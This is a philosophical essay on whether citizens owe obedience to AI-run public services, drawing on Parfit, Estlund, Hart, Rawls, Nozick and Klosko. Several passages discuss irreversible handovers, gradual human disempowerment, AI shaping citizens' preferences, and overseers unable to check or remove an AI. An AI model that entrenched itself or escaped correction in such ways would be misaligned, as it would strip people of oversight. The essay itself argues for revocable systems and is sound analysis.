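Putting benefits, tax and hospitals under AI would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist without it. After a few generations, the people who inherited the 150 might all be different people from those who would have inherited the 120.

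This leads to what the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he imagines a community that chooses a cheap energy policy, which kills many people in floods and heat waves centuries later. Their lives were worth living, and they would never have existed under the more expensive policy, so the choice wasn't worse for them. Similarly, the claimant's great-granddaughter can't say the handover made her worse off, because she would probably never have been born without it.

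Parfit still thought the cheap policy was wrong. He compares two women who each have a child who will die at forty. Any child of Sarah's would have the same disease, so she does nothing wrong. Clare could have waited two months and had a different child who would live to eighty, and most people think she should have waited. Each child has a life worth living, and neither mother made her child worse off. By the same reasoning, a government that could leave only unamendable institutions might do no wrong by leaving them. If it could have left the 120 but chose the 150, it may have acted wrongly even though nobody is worse off.

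Some philosophers, such as David Boonin, hold that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. Others say that we can harm people by leaving them below a decent standard, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Rawls's standard for later generations is a just set of basic institutions. People with no say over their institutions could fall below that standard however rich they were.

The problem also affects Rawls's revised test. If you ask someone which savings rule she would want her ancestors to have followed, she might reply "whichever one led to my birth", and she would then be approving of anything they did. Mogensen suggests that the parties should instead choose the rule they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, since they can infer from their choice how earlier generations behaved. They already know that they exist, so learning this can't make their existence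 more or less likely, and they can concentrate on how well off they are.

Whichever view is right, the non-identity problem concerns what the government did to the great-granddaughter, not what she owes the system. A man whose parents met because an army occupied their town would not exist without the occupation, but he has no duty to obey the occupiers.

She also wouldn't have a duty just because the minister guessed correctly that she would benefit, since a presumed benefit is not an agreement. The government of the day could ask for her actual agreement once she grows up, but there is no point in asking if she has inherited the 150.

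Even if she said she was happy with the system, that might not show much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that new technology could let people shape the preferences of future generations. A system that ran the schools as well as the benefits office might produce citizens who approved of it. Parents and teachers also shape children's views, but they don't all teach the same thing.

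### Nobody chooses what they inherit

The minister can fairly reply that nobody chooses the language, borders, laws or debts they are born into. If a government could leave only what its successors had agreed to, it could leave them nothing, and they would be much worse off. Some inheritances are also very hard to change. Engineers settled the width of most railway tracks in the nineteenth century, and rebuilding them all now would be extremely expensive.

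But a railway doesn't make new decisions about its passengers. Ordinary institutions, unlike the AI system, also need each new generation to run them. Police, judges and clerks have to carry out a harsh law, and when they retire, younger people with different views replace them. The replacements may interpret the law more generously, stop enforcing it or refuse to work under it, so even a law that nobody can formally amend tends to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that regimes have always found it hard to keep their supporters loyal, and that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI. An unamendable AI system can therefore keep a rule in force after everyone who believed in it has died.

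As in the agency case, this can happen even if nobody forbids amendment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which institutions lose so much human expertise that restoring it would mean taking money away from AI systems that work better. It argues that rational institutions would not do this. It warns that by 2050, systems set up around 2026 could be pursuing values that most people no longer hold. The scenario is speculative, but it requires only that each government make reasonable cuts to its spending on staff.

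The fact that people already leave later generations with some things nobody can undo does not justify handing control to AI irreversibly. Rawls says that voters can seriously wrong later generations by causing irreversible damage, and that their decision deserves less deference because the people it injures are absent.

### Wronging later people by refusing

A government can also wrong later people by being too cautious about AI. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues for a right of access to AI. This right would oblige the present generation to provide access fairly now and to protect the environment and infrastructure that later generations will need for it. If later people have a claim to useful AI, refusing to build it may be as unjust as leaving them without schools.

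The just savings principle supports part of this charge. Suppose a country's benefits office is so short of staff that claims take two years and officials lose half the files. Without AI, the country will leave its successors 80, below the 100 they need. With a revocable AI system, it could leave them 120. A government that refuses the system because it dislikes computers fails in its duty to help establish just institutions, and the people who later wait two years for their money can fairly blame it.

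The charge of injustice is weaker above 100. On Rawls's principle, a government that leaves 105 when it could have left 120 may have been foolish but not unjust. English accepted that progress and culture are good, but didn't think producing them was "entirely a question of justice". Picchio would presumably judge such a government more harshly.

The minister could go further and say that a government that chooses the 120 takes 30 away from everyone who comes later. That is true, and some of them may resent it, though they can usually still make the handover themselves. Even if they do, people who needed the money before then will never get it.

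That cost shouldn't fall on the claimant. If the government funds its reserve of caseworkers by cutting benefits, the poorest people alive today will be paying for the freedom of people who may be much richer. Rawls sets the rate of saving from the point of view of the worst-off in each generation, and English wanted the best-off to do the saving. The claimant can support keeping the caseworkers and still insist that wealthier taxpayers pay for them.

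## Normative consent: when refusing would be wrong

Suppose the minister admits that the claimant has refused to accept the agency's AI system and won't change her mind. The minister could still say that the claimant ought to accept it, and that people can't escape a duty by wrongly refusing to take it on. This sounds high-handed, but in some situations it is hard to deny.

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), the American philosopher David Estlund argues that someone is under an authority if it would be morally wrong for her to refuse it, whether or not she has refused. He calls this normative consent. Other theories of hypothetical consent rely on what people would choose if they were rational or impartial, while Estlund's relies on what they would choose if they did the right thing.

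### Why should a refusal always count?

Estlund divides the consent theory of authority into three parts. The libertarian clause is that nobody has authority over a person without her consent. The authority clause is that her consent establishes authority. The nullity proviso is that her consent is void under some conditions, such as coercion or a serious mistake about what she is agreeing to.

Someone's agreement has to meet various standards before it counts, but those standards don't apply to her refusal, which counts even if she has no good reason for it. Estlund asks why a refusal can't be void too.

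A consent theorist might answer that the standards exist to make sure an agreement expresses what the person wants, and a selfish refusal may express that perfectly. But most consent theorists also reject some agreements that people sincerely want to make, such as an agreement to become a slave. If an agreement can be void for moral reasons, perhaps a refusal can be as well. Estlund's argument goes like this:

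1. If a person validly consents to an authority, she is under it.
2. If her refusal is void, then as far as authority goes, she is where she would have been if she had consented.
3. Her refusal is void if it was wrong.
4. So a person who wrongly refuses an authority is under it anyway.

Consent theorists already accept the first step, and the second only explains what "void" means. The controversial claim is that wrongful refusals are void, and Estlund supports it with an example.

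### The flight attendant and the bandages

After a plane crash, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured turns to a passenger called Joe and says, "You! I need you to do as I say!" Joe would be wrong to refuse. If he refuses anyway, consent theory implies that her instructions have no authority over him, although he may have other duties to the injured. He gets out of it because, as Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". (Estlund assumes that Joe didn't consent by boarding the plane, since nobody can consent without realising it. Puryear, who thinks people can, might disagree.)

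The attendant then tells Joe to fetch bandages from an overhead locker. Joe correctly thinks it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Estlund says he should fetch the bandages anyway, unless the stakes are especially high. If Joe had to follow her only when she was right, she would be a useful guide with no authority. Because he must obey even when she makes a modest mistake, his duty seems to come from her instruction.

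The minister needs a duty of this kind because any system that decides benefit claims will get some of them wrong. If claimants had a duty to accept only its correct decisions, each would have to judge for herself which decisions were correct.

### Refusals that do count

A refusal can be wrong and still be binding. Someone may be wrong to refuse another person's touch, perhaps because of a promise, but nobody may touch her unless she actually agrees. If you have lent me your car several times and I won't lend you mine to go to the cinema, I am behaving badly, but you still may not take it. However, Estlund thinks a flatmate who objects every time you want to play music eventually loses the power to forbid it.

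He admits that he doesn't know exactly what separates these cases. He tentatively suggests that void refusals of touching or borrowing would permit people to do things to you or your property, whereas a void refusal of authority only gives you a duty. It doesn't even permit the other person to issue orders.

The legal philosopher William Edmundson (2011), in *Consent and Its Cousins*, tested the theory by imagining a rich man holding a $5 bill when a starving man asks for it. The rich man would be very wrong to refuse. If wrongful refusals are void, it seems we should treat the money as already given. Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, answers that treating it as given would permit the starving man to do things to the rich man, such as stopping him from taking the bill back, and that normative consent never permits anyone to do anything.

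This makes the theory more plausible but much less useful to the minister. Even if the claimant has a duty to accept the system's decisions, it doesn't follow that the agency may stop her payments or search her bank records when she ignores them. The board couldn't use normative consent to justify docking the packer's pay either. Enforcement in either case would need a separate argument.

### Is the duty to help enough?

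One objection is that perhaps whatever makes it wrong to refuse the attendant's authority already gives her that authority, so consent adds nothing. Estlund replies that whether to accept a new authority is a different question from whether one already exists. A driver might ask a passenger to follow his requests about looking after the car. Refusing could be rude enough to be wrong, even though the driver had no authority before he asked. Estlund also rejects the assumption that reasons always pass along a chain, which would mean that whatever makes it wrong to refuse itself creates the authority. Enoch accepts that assumption in the parallel argument about hypothetical consent.

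Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, objects more simply that the attendant may have no authority at all. Joe has a duty to help injured people, and the attendant is well placed to organise the help. Edmundson's character George "Foghorn" Wilson, an ageing child actor with a booming voice, could do the same job after a crash. People should follow Foghorn because he is the only one they can hear, but nobody thinks his voice gives him a right to command. An AI system that can message every phone in a city could reach at least as many people as Foghorn, but that wouldn't give it a right to command them either.

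Estlund agrees that Foghorn has no authority, because people may ignore him as soon as he points them the wrong way. He uses the bandages example to show that the attendant is different. But suppose the helpers would save ten people if they all followed Joe's plan, nine if they all followed the attendant's, and six if they split up. Joe should fetch the bandages simply because splitting up would save three fewer people. Maring thinks it is at least as plausible that Joe may slip away for water if doing so would disrupt nothing and leave the injured better off.

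Maring seems to be right about that case, but such cases are rare, because someone standing in wreckage can seldom be sure that leaving the plan will do no harm. In a short emergency, then, people following either view would do nearly the same thing. The views differ more clearly in the case of the agency. If the system wrongly turns the claimant down, and she could correct the mistake without harming anyone, then on Maring's view she has no reason to treat its decision as final.

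In *Against Normative Consent* (2016), Frank presents a dilemma. If Joe already has a duty to do exactly what the attendant says, his consent is unnecessary. If his duty is more general, obeying her is only one of the ways he could choose to fulfil it. Joe may not have many options in the wreckage, but the claimant does. If she has a duty to help keep the benefits system fair, she could fulfil it by filling in her forms honestly and campaigning for more caseworkers.

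Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, also thinks Joe's duty is to get an urgent task done, and adds that this duty covers only instructions relevant to the task. The attendant can send Joe for bandages but can't tell him how to vote. This limit is sensible even if Estlund is right that the attendant has authority.

### Nobody asked the claimant

Most people never get an opportunity to accept or refuse their government, and it seems odd to say that they wrongly refused something nobody offered them. Estlund calls this the opportunity objection. He imagines Jodi, who would be bound by an authority whether she accepted or refused it. Her answer would make no difference, so he can't see why she should be free of that authority just because nobody asked her.

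That is a good answer if we already know her refusal would have been wrong, but asking her is often how we find out. The claimant may have a medical condition that the system handles badly, or the system may have confused her with someone else last year. A government that never asks her could easily mistake a reasonable refusal for a wrongful one.

A more basic objection is that citizens have no duty to consent to anything. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that they do, starting with courts. A world without public criminal justice would be a humanitarian disaster on the scale of world poverty, and everyone has some duty to help prevent it. Estlund thinks people's commitment to obeying the courts also matters in itself, much as a wedding vow can matter whether or not it changes how the couple behave. So anyone asked to make that commitment would be wrong to refuse. He extends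 the argument to democratic lawmaking.

The philosopher Henry Richardson replied that in an existing democracy, people may trust one another to obey the law without having promised to. In his 2011 reply, Estlund points to a "compliance gap", such as the $353 billion that the American tax authority estimated it lost to domestic tax evasion in 2001. He suggests that many lawbreakers think they are justified, and that they could hardly think so if they had promised to obey, though he admits this is partly conjecture.

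Whatever its merits for taxes, the argument from the compliance gap gets weaker as machines enforce more of the rules. If the agency's system checks every claim against payroll records and pays only what it has approved, a promise from the claimant would add very little. As the system depends less on people's cooperation, it becomes harder to show that they would be wrong to withhold it.

### An AI system in the attendant's place

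At least four things make it wrong for Joe to refuse. People need help urgently, the arrangement will be over in a few hours, the attendant evidently knows what she is doing, and nobody else could do the job better. It also matters that she isn't asking him to risk his life.

In another case, a river floods a town at night. The fire service has an AI system that monitors the water gauges, drone pictures and position of every boat. It asks a man with a motorboat to follow its directions until morning. The table compares this flood system with the two versions of the agency.

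| What made refusal wrong | Flood system | Revocable agency | Irreversible agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | People may drown tonight | Some claims can't wait, but many can | Making the handover permanent can nearly always wait |
| Short duration | Until morning | Open-ended, but parliament can end it | No end |
| Evident competence | Boat crews soon see whether people are where it said | Appeals and published error rates give some evidence | Nobody is left who can check its decisions |
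| No better alternative | No human dispatcher could direct forty boats as well | Caseworkers can still decide claims | None, because the government let the caseworkers go |

The man with the boat would be wrong to refuse just because the dispatcher is a machine. If it sends him along the high street when he knows the lane behind the church is slightly quicker, he can point this out, but he should probably comply if it repeats the instruction. He may refuse if it sends him towards a weir.

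Urgency here means more than importance. Estlund remarks that if one religion were true, a temple to its god might be enormously valuable, but believers couldn't impose a duty on their neighbours to help build it. A drowning person, by contrast, has a claim on our help. A minister who says that AI will transform public services is describing a benefit more like the temple than like a rescue.

The agency's case can sometimes closely resemble that of the flood system. After the flood, 4,000 people claim emergency payments, and the agency's caseworkers can settle 80 claims in an eight-hour day, so the last claimant would wait 50 working days. If the AI system settles 3,600 simple claims overnight, the caseworkers can finish the other 400 in five days. One person with a simple claim who insists on a caseworker delays everyone behind her by six minutes, but if 1,000 people insist, the queue grows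 by twelve and a half days.

Someone who insists on a caseworker only because she dislikes computers is arguably wronging the people who really need one. She isn't wronging them if her claim is complicated or the system has misjudged her before. Once the queue has gone, refusing the system mostly wastes her own time, which might be foolish but isn't like leaving injured people in a wreck. The case also gives the system no authority to write next year's rules, because parliament has time to write them itself.

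No similar argument supports handing over control irreversibly. If the attendant asked Joe to obey her for the rest of his life, he could refuse without doing anything wrong. If she wouldn't treat the injured until he agreed, the fault would be hers. Rome appointed dictators in emergencies, but for six months at most. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) recalls that Cincinnatus resigned in 458 BC after sixteen days. Rost thinks such limits worked because other people could watch the dictator and punish him for staying on. Overseers might not be able to do this with an AI system far more capable than they are.

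Estlund's argument also has a built-in limit, because a person whose refusal is void is bound only as far as valid consent would have bound her. If Mill is right that nobody can validly agree to give up all her future liberty, then nobody can acquire a duty to give it up by wrongly refusing.

We can imagine a disaster, perhaps an engineered plague, that only an AI system nobody can switch off could prevent. Refusing that system might be wrong. But the government would have to show that no revocable system would do, and people would have this reason to obey only while the danger lasted.

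### What makes it the boss?

Evident competence needs more care. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best should be in charge, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know far more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund writes that the question sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

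An answer has to pass what he calls the qualified acceptability requirement. A justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, including many that are mistaken. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he explains that crazy or vicious views don't count as qualified, so a racist can't veto equal rights. But even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, they wouldn't be entitled to rule everyone else, because other people can reasonably doubt that they are right.

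Estlund uses this test against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. They may know more, but they may also share biases nobody has yet thought to look for, just as people once overlooked the effects of race and sex. The philosopher David Copp and others object that this gives weight to mere speculation. Estlund answers that the suspicion doesn't need to be true, as long as a reasonable person could hold it.

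The same suspicion is at least as reasonable about an AI system that decides who deserves help. Its training may have given it a bias that no audit has tested for, and people have much less experience with such systems than with graduates. *Political Authority and Expertise* makes the related point that sufficiently robust expertise doesn't exist on many complex political questions. *Authority and Expertise* argues that even where it does exist, citizens may be unable to identify the experts reliably or agree on who they are.

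These doubts have much less force against the flood system. Everyone wants the people rescued from the roofs, and anyone in a boat can see whether the system is finding them. Hall argues that some arrangements favouring knowledge could pass Estlund's test even in politics, if they only reduced the influence of people who were clearly ignorant. By similar reasoning, it would be hard to object to software that only stopped caseworkers from approving miscalculated sums.

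Rost distinguishes reasoning that engineers can't yet inspect from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. The man in the boat can put up with either for a night because he can judge the results, but the claimant can't judge a benefits policy so easily. If she couldn't follow the reasons for it even in principle, she would have no way to tell whether she could accept them.

The minister has a better argument from parliament's authority than from the system's abilities. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when mistaken, because the trial is a reasonably reliable procedure that people with different outlooks can accept. If a decent parliament has told the agency to use the system, supervises it and can remove it, the claimant may have a duty to accept some mistaken decisions, though she can still appeal. But she would owe that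 duty to parliament's law, which the system only applies.

That argument doesn't extend to a permanent handover. Copp suggested that a justification needs to satisfy only the reasonable views people actually hold. Estlund wants it to survive any reasonable view they might come to hold, because people change their minds, and a middle-aged citizen shouldn't be stuck with a justification he accepted at college. Even if every reasonable voter favoured the irreversible agency today, some could reasonably reject it in ten years, when they could no longer reverse the decision.

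### When saying no would be wrong

Refusing an AI system's directions could be wrong, then, when other people are in serious need and following the directions would not be too great a burden. The directions must cover only the help those people need and stop when the need ends. Ordinary people must also be able to see that the system is good at the task, and there must be no human who could direct it as well in time. If the warehouse catches fire and the scheduling system directs everyone to the clear exits, the packer would be wrong to hold up the queue on the stairs while she demanded a human manager. She has no such duty to accept the roster it sends her for next week.

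It would be strange to say that she owes this duty to the software. Estlund says that when a drowning swimmer shouts for help, the swimmer's need creates the duty and the shout only alerts people to it. An AI system also tells each person what to do, but the need still belongs to someone else. Steingrüber and Baum argue similarly that if an AI's rules coerce its users, the coercer is whoever set the rules, and the AI is only the means.

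The fire service, as the operator, has a larger role. It vouches for its system, answers for the system's mistakes and can tell the man with the boat to go home. If he has agreed to work for the service that night, he also owes the service something. Otherwise, he owes his help only to the people on the roofs, and he wrongs them if he stays in bed. If the system told him to leave them there and rescue its supplier's servers, he would have no duty to obey.

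## Fair play: duties that come from receiving benefits

In a flood, the duty to help comes from other people's need. In an ordinary year, the minister could appeal to what the claimant has received. She sleeps safely because other people obey the law, and their taxes fund her benefits. If she takes these things but ignores the rules whenever they don't suit her, she is taking advantage of everyone who follows them. Philosophers call the idea behind this complaint the principle of fair play, or of fairness. It helps the minister's case because it doesn't require the claimant to have agreed to anything.

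### What Hart and Rawls require

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in 1955. It has four conditions:

1. Several people carry on a joint enterprise.
2. The enterprise has rules that limit what each of them may do.
3. Some of them have accepted those limits when their turn came.
4. Someone has benefited because they did.

The people who accepted the limits then have a right to expect the same of the person who benefited. Officials may enforce the rules, but she owes her obedience to the other participants. So if the claimant has a duty of fair play, she owes it to her fellow citizens, not to the agency or its software.

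Rawls added to these conditions in a 1964 essay. The scheme must be just and must benefit everyone in it. It must need nearly everyone's cooperation, but each person must be able to enjoy the results without doing her part. She must also have accepted the benefits, whereas Hart had written only that she benefited.

Simmons thinks some of these conditions are unnecessary. Suppose a neighbourhood bans evening lawn-watering to protect the water pressure, although the pressure would hold up if half the residents ignored the ban. A resident who waters her lawn in the evening harms nobody's supply, but she still treats the others unfairly. Simmons also doubts that the whole scheme has to be just. He thinks each person owes a share of the burdens in proportion to the benefits the scheme gives her, so people it treats badly owe less.

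### Why this isn't consent

Because Rawls required acceptance, some readers took fair play to be a kind of consent. The philosopher John Ladd described it as "consent through participation". Simmons answers with a story about a neighbourhood whose tap water is polluted. The residents vote to dig a well and share the work. Jones votes against it and says he will have nothing to do with it. Once the well is finished, he envies his neighbours and takes water from it every night. He plainly owes them a share of the work even though he hasn't consented, and he would owe it even if he shouted "I'll never consent" while filling his bucket.

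The difference matters to the claimant because her best replies to the consent theories don't work against fair play. She could say she never knew that filing a claim meant accepting anything, but Jones can acquire his duty without realising that taking water creates one. She could also say she had no real choice, since she couldn't pay the rent without the money. That would undermine her consent, but a man who drinks from his neighbours' well because he is desperately thirsty can still be expected to take a turn at the pump once he has recovered.

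### Your day on the public address system

Robert Nozick gives the best-known argument against the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In his example, some of your neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the neighbourhood. They post a list that assigns a day to each of the 365 adults who live there, including you. On their day, each person is to play records, read out news bulletins and tell amusing stories, and people can easily swap days. For 138 days everyone does their part, and you have sometimes opened your window to listen, enjoyed the music and laughed at a story. Nozick asks whether you have to give up your day when it arrives.

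Nozick says you surely don't owe a day of your own, since you may have known all along that 364 days of other people's entertainment weren't worth giving one up. He adds that nobody can give people benefits, such as by throwing books into their houses, and then demand payment.

The example refutes the claim that benefiting from a joint enterprise is enough to create a duty to contribute. Nozick draws the much stronger conclusion that people have such duties only if they consent, and Jones is a counterexample to that. Nozick also considers a weaker condition, that the benefits to a person outweigh the burden of contributing. He objects that the broadcasts might be only just worth a day of your time, while your neighbours value them far more, and it would be odd if you owed as much as they do. Simmons suggests that you might then owe an hour instead.

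Some AI services resemble the broadcasts. Suppose a council puts an assistant on every resident's phone and later asks each resident to spend an evening a month correcting its mistakes. A resident who has found the assistant handy for looking up bus times has no duty to give up her evening.

### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

Simmons thinks Nozick missed the distinction between receiving a benefit and accepting one. You merely receive a benefit if a stranger mows your lawn while you are away, but you accept it if he asks first and you say yes. To accept a benefit, you must either have tried to get it and succeeded, or have taken it willingly and knowingly. Jones accepted the water, but the listener at the window had the broadcasts more or less forced on her.

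Police protection includes both kinds of benefit. Someone who asks the police to watch her house while she is on holiday accepts their help. But patrols make the streets safer for everybody, and she could avoid that benefit only by moving away. Simmons calls benefits like this open. He thinks people can accept an open benefit only if they understand that other people's cooperation produces it and believe it is worth what they must give in return. He doubts that many citizens meet this condition. Some barely notice what the state does for them, some think it demands too much, and others think they have bought its services with their taxes. He concludes that fair play binds very few citizens, if any. By 1971 Rawls had also given up on fair play as a general basis for obedience, though he thought it could still bind people who take special advantage of the system, for instance by running for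 office.

This standard may be too strict. Klosko reports in *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law* that the political theorist Richard Dagger thinks people voluntarily accept public benefits when they build their lives around roads and communications without being forced to. Simmons finds it odd to say that people have volunteered for something by going about their ordinary business.

Neither view helps the warehouse board much. The packer accepts her wages willingly, but she earns them by working, so she isn't a free rider. If she skips a shift without warning, her colleagues have to pick her orders and can fairly complain, but they could complain just as much if a human had written the roster.

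### Goods that nobody can do without

The American political theorist George Klosko thinks voluntary acceptance is unnecessary when the benefit is important enough. Nozick's examples seem convincing, Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues, because they involve things people could easily live without. He proposes three conditions under which someone has a duty to contribute to a good that she can't avoid receiving:

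1. The good is worth what it costs people to provide it.
2. It is presumptively beneficial, meaning that we can presume everyone needs it for an acceptable life.
3. The scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly.

Klosko's main example is a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants organise compulsory military service for men and women, with yearly reserve duty into middle age. One resident would rather not serve. Enough others serve to keep everyone safe without him, and he never asked for the scheme. Still, it is hard to deny that he ought to serve, unless he has a strong excuse such as bad health or a conscientious objection. Klosko makes the same argument about driving restrictions in a territory with dangerous air pollution, and about water rationing during a drought.

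The first condition rules out hopeless causes. Thucydides describes the people of Melos facing an Athenian force they had almost no chance of resisting. Their freedom was immensely valuable, but Klosko doubts that a Melian had a duty to join a defence that would probably get everyone killed.

Hume's objection to tacit consent was that if a person can't do without something, her taking it is poor evidence that she agreed to the terms. Klosko's second condition uses the same fact to support an obligation, because he thinks her need for the benefit overrides her usual right to decide for herself. A minister who had given up on consent would find this argument very attractive.

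Klosko (1998), in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, holds that a scheme may tell people what to contribute when it supplies something indispensable that requires coordination. The broadcasts are not indispensable, so if the organisers demand a whole day, a listener can offer an hour, and if they threaten to shut the system down, she can let them. Residents of the threatened territory can't do without its defence, and that defence requires coordination because a thousand people can't defend a border if each decides where to stand.

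### Roads, parks and the rest of the budget

Governments also repair roads and run parks, which people could live without. Klosko rejects the argument that enough of these smaller goods add up to something indispensable. If it is wrong to make someone pay for one thing she could do without, making her pay for twenty seems worse.

He argues instead that someone who already has a duty to support a scheme because it gives her indispensable protection must also support the smaller goods it provides, unless she can show that the whole package has become unfair or no longer worth the burden. The scheme's members must first prove that she owes them anything, but after that it is up to her to prove that the extras have released her.

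This is a sensible way to run a budget, but it can require people to pay for many things that aren't worth the cost to them. Suppose security and the courts are worth 1,000 a year to a taxpayer and cost her 400. The council then adds a chatbot that is worth 1 to her and costs her 3. The package is now worth 1,001 and costs 403, so she still has to pay, although she loses 2 on the chatbot. The council could add 300 extras like this before the package cost her as much as it was worth. Klosko would stop it sooner, because he thinks the benefits must clearly exceed the burdens and the procedure for choosing extras must be fair. Even so, a government could make people pay for many unwelcome AI projects by bundling them with policing that people value.

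### Is it really about fairness?

Klosko's critics suspect that his argument rests on a natural duty, one that people have without doing anything to acquire it, rather than on fair play. If the argument depends on everyone needing security, then perhaps people should support it simply because others need it, whether or not they benefit themselves. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (Klosko, 2020) attributes versions of this objection to Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green.

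Klosko replies by comparing Anne, who lives in a community whose members defend her, with Ben, who lives outside the protected area. If neither contributes, the members have a much stronger complaint against Anne, but a duty based only on other people's need for defence would apply equally to both. He adds that duties to rescue strangers usually stop when the sacrifice gets too great. We would condemn someone who let a man drown to save her shoes, but not someone who refused to enter a collapsing building to rescue a person inside. Soldiers can die defending a country, and a duty to reciprocate when others run the same risk more easily explains why people could be required to take it.

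The comparison shows that receiving a benefit matters, though other people's need may matter too. *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (Klosko, 2004) combines fairness with a natural duty of justice and a principle of the common good. Fairness better explains duties to support less essential services. Taylor doubts that anyone could have a natural duty to give everybody access to a national park. It is easier to believe that people who enjoy an existing park have a duty to help pay for it.

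### Four public services

Suppose AI systems run four services in the claimant's town, and that each is worth its cost.

| Service | What residents get | Could they do without it? | What Klosko's conditions support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch | An ambulance or fire engine within minutes | No | Paying for it, not misusing it, giving way to its vehicles |
| Benefit decisions | An income if they lose their own | Not without the income | Paying in, making honest claims |
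| Tax assessment | The money for the other services | Not if those services are to continue | Paying the assessed amount, with a right to appeal |
| Municipal chatbot | Quick answers about bins and parking | Yes | At most, a few pence on the tax bill |

Emergency dispatch is the clearest case. A resident who never calls for help still benefits, because firefighters sent to a fire next door can stop it from reaching her flat. If she blocks an ambulance because she dislikes the software that sent it, she wrongs the neighbour waiting for it and everyone else who gives way to it.

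Tax assessment gives residents nothing directly, but the indispensable services depend on it. If all taxpayers could choose their own share, some would honestly underestimate it and others would cheat, so somebody has to set a figure. A taxpayer may therefore have a duty to pay a bill that she thinks is slightly too high and to appeal afterwards. That duty is much weaker if nobody can explain how the system reached the figure, because she can't tell whether she is being charged more than her share.

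Benefit decisions are more complicated because a claimant applies for the money, and so accepts it even by Simmons's strict standard. In return, she should fill in the form truthfully and report any work she finds. Other people owe her something too. Klosko, in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, argues that putting compatriots' welfare first can be justified because they cooperate to supply one another with security. If the claimant has kept the law and paid her taxes for twenty years, a wrongful refusal denies her one of the main benefits of a scheme whose burdens she has carried.

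The system's mistakes can also make the scheme unfair. A fair scheme can impose unequal burdens, as when some soldiers die in a war and others work in offices, but there must be good grounds for the difference. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 2% of all eligible claims and 8% of those from people with irregular work. Once the agency knows this and doesn't fix it, those workers are being wrongly refused more often so that everyone else can get faster service, and they have reason to say that they no longer owe the scheme their full cooperation.

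Nobody needs the chatbot. Residents may owe their share of its cost as part of the larger package, but they don't wrong anyone by phoning the town hall instead of using it.

### Needing security and needing AI to provide it

So far the argument concerns ambulances, incomes and public money, but the minister wants to defend the AI systems that provide them. People can't live acceptable lives without some protection from crime, but that doesn't show that they need AI-run policing, since until recently everyone managed without it.

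Klosko deals with a similar problem in a footnote about whether citizens must report for duty when their country has chosen a draft but could meet its defence needs with volunteers. He says that no particular method is necessary before the country decides, and citizens can argue for any of them. Once it has chosen the draft, that is the only method in operation, so citizens must comply, though they keep the right to work for a change.

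This seems right for emergency dispatch. Two rival dispatchers might send the same ambulance to opposite ends of town, so the town has to pick one. If a fair vote has picked the AI system, a resident who prefers human dispatchers should still answer its questions when she rings for help. It is less clearly right for welfare benefits. Caseworkers and software can decide claims side by side, as banks have both cashiers and machines. A claimant who asks for a caseworker may lengthen the queue, but she doesn't disrupt the scheme the way a soldier does by choosing his own post.

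She might also say that a service delivered this way isn't a benefit to her. Simmons, quoted by Klosko, wrote in 1993 that whether goods benefit people depends partly on how much they mind the way those goods are provided. But people have an obvious motive to exaggerate how much they mind. *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (Klosko, 2014) describes a woman who will die without a new kidney. She refuses one from a group of organ donors, but the group's doctors sedate her and operate anyway. She owes the donors nothing, though she would owe them her share if she had refused only because she knew they would operate regardless. Refusing national defence is also safe, because the army will go on protecting the person who refuses it. Klosko therefore asks objectors to explain how they would cope if refusing meant going without. A sincere pacifist, who objects to violence as a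 means of security, might be able to do so.

While the human dispatch room is open, a resident who objects to AI-run dispatch can easily answer that she would use the human one. If the government closes the room, she can pass the test only by saying that she would go without ambulances, which hardly anyone could honestly say. The closure makes her objection look insincere even though her opinion hasn't changed.

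### When the alternative has gone

People who need a service can come to need AI to run it. Attacks on a power grid might unfold too fast for any human team to respond, within seconds, which would make AI-run defence of the grid about as indispensable as electricity. That wouldn't make AI-run courts indispensable too. People's standards for what they can acceptably live without also rise over time. Nobody had antibiotics in 1900, but today we would call a life without them unacceptable. If AI emergency dispatch saves many more lives than human dispatch, people may eventually consider it unacceptable to go without that too.

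The case is different if the government closes the gap by removing the alternative. Suppose emergency dispatch is worth 100 to a resident, and human dispatchers cost her 14 while the AI system costs 10. When both are available, the AI system leaves her with 90 instead of 86, a welcome gain of 4 that she could easily do without. Then the government dismisses the dispatchers and closes their training college. She would now have no emergency dispatch if the AI system stopped, so the system appears to be worth 90 to her. Yet she is no better off than when she had a choice. The supplier could even raise its price to 60, and the service would still pass the test of being worth its cost.

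If a system is always compared with having nothing, a government can create a duty to support almost any system by destroying its rivals. It would be fairer to compare the system with the best alternative that people had or could have again. If retraining dispatchers would take three years, residents need the AI system for three years, and the argument from necessity no longer applies after that.

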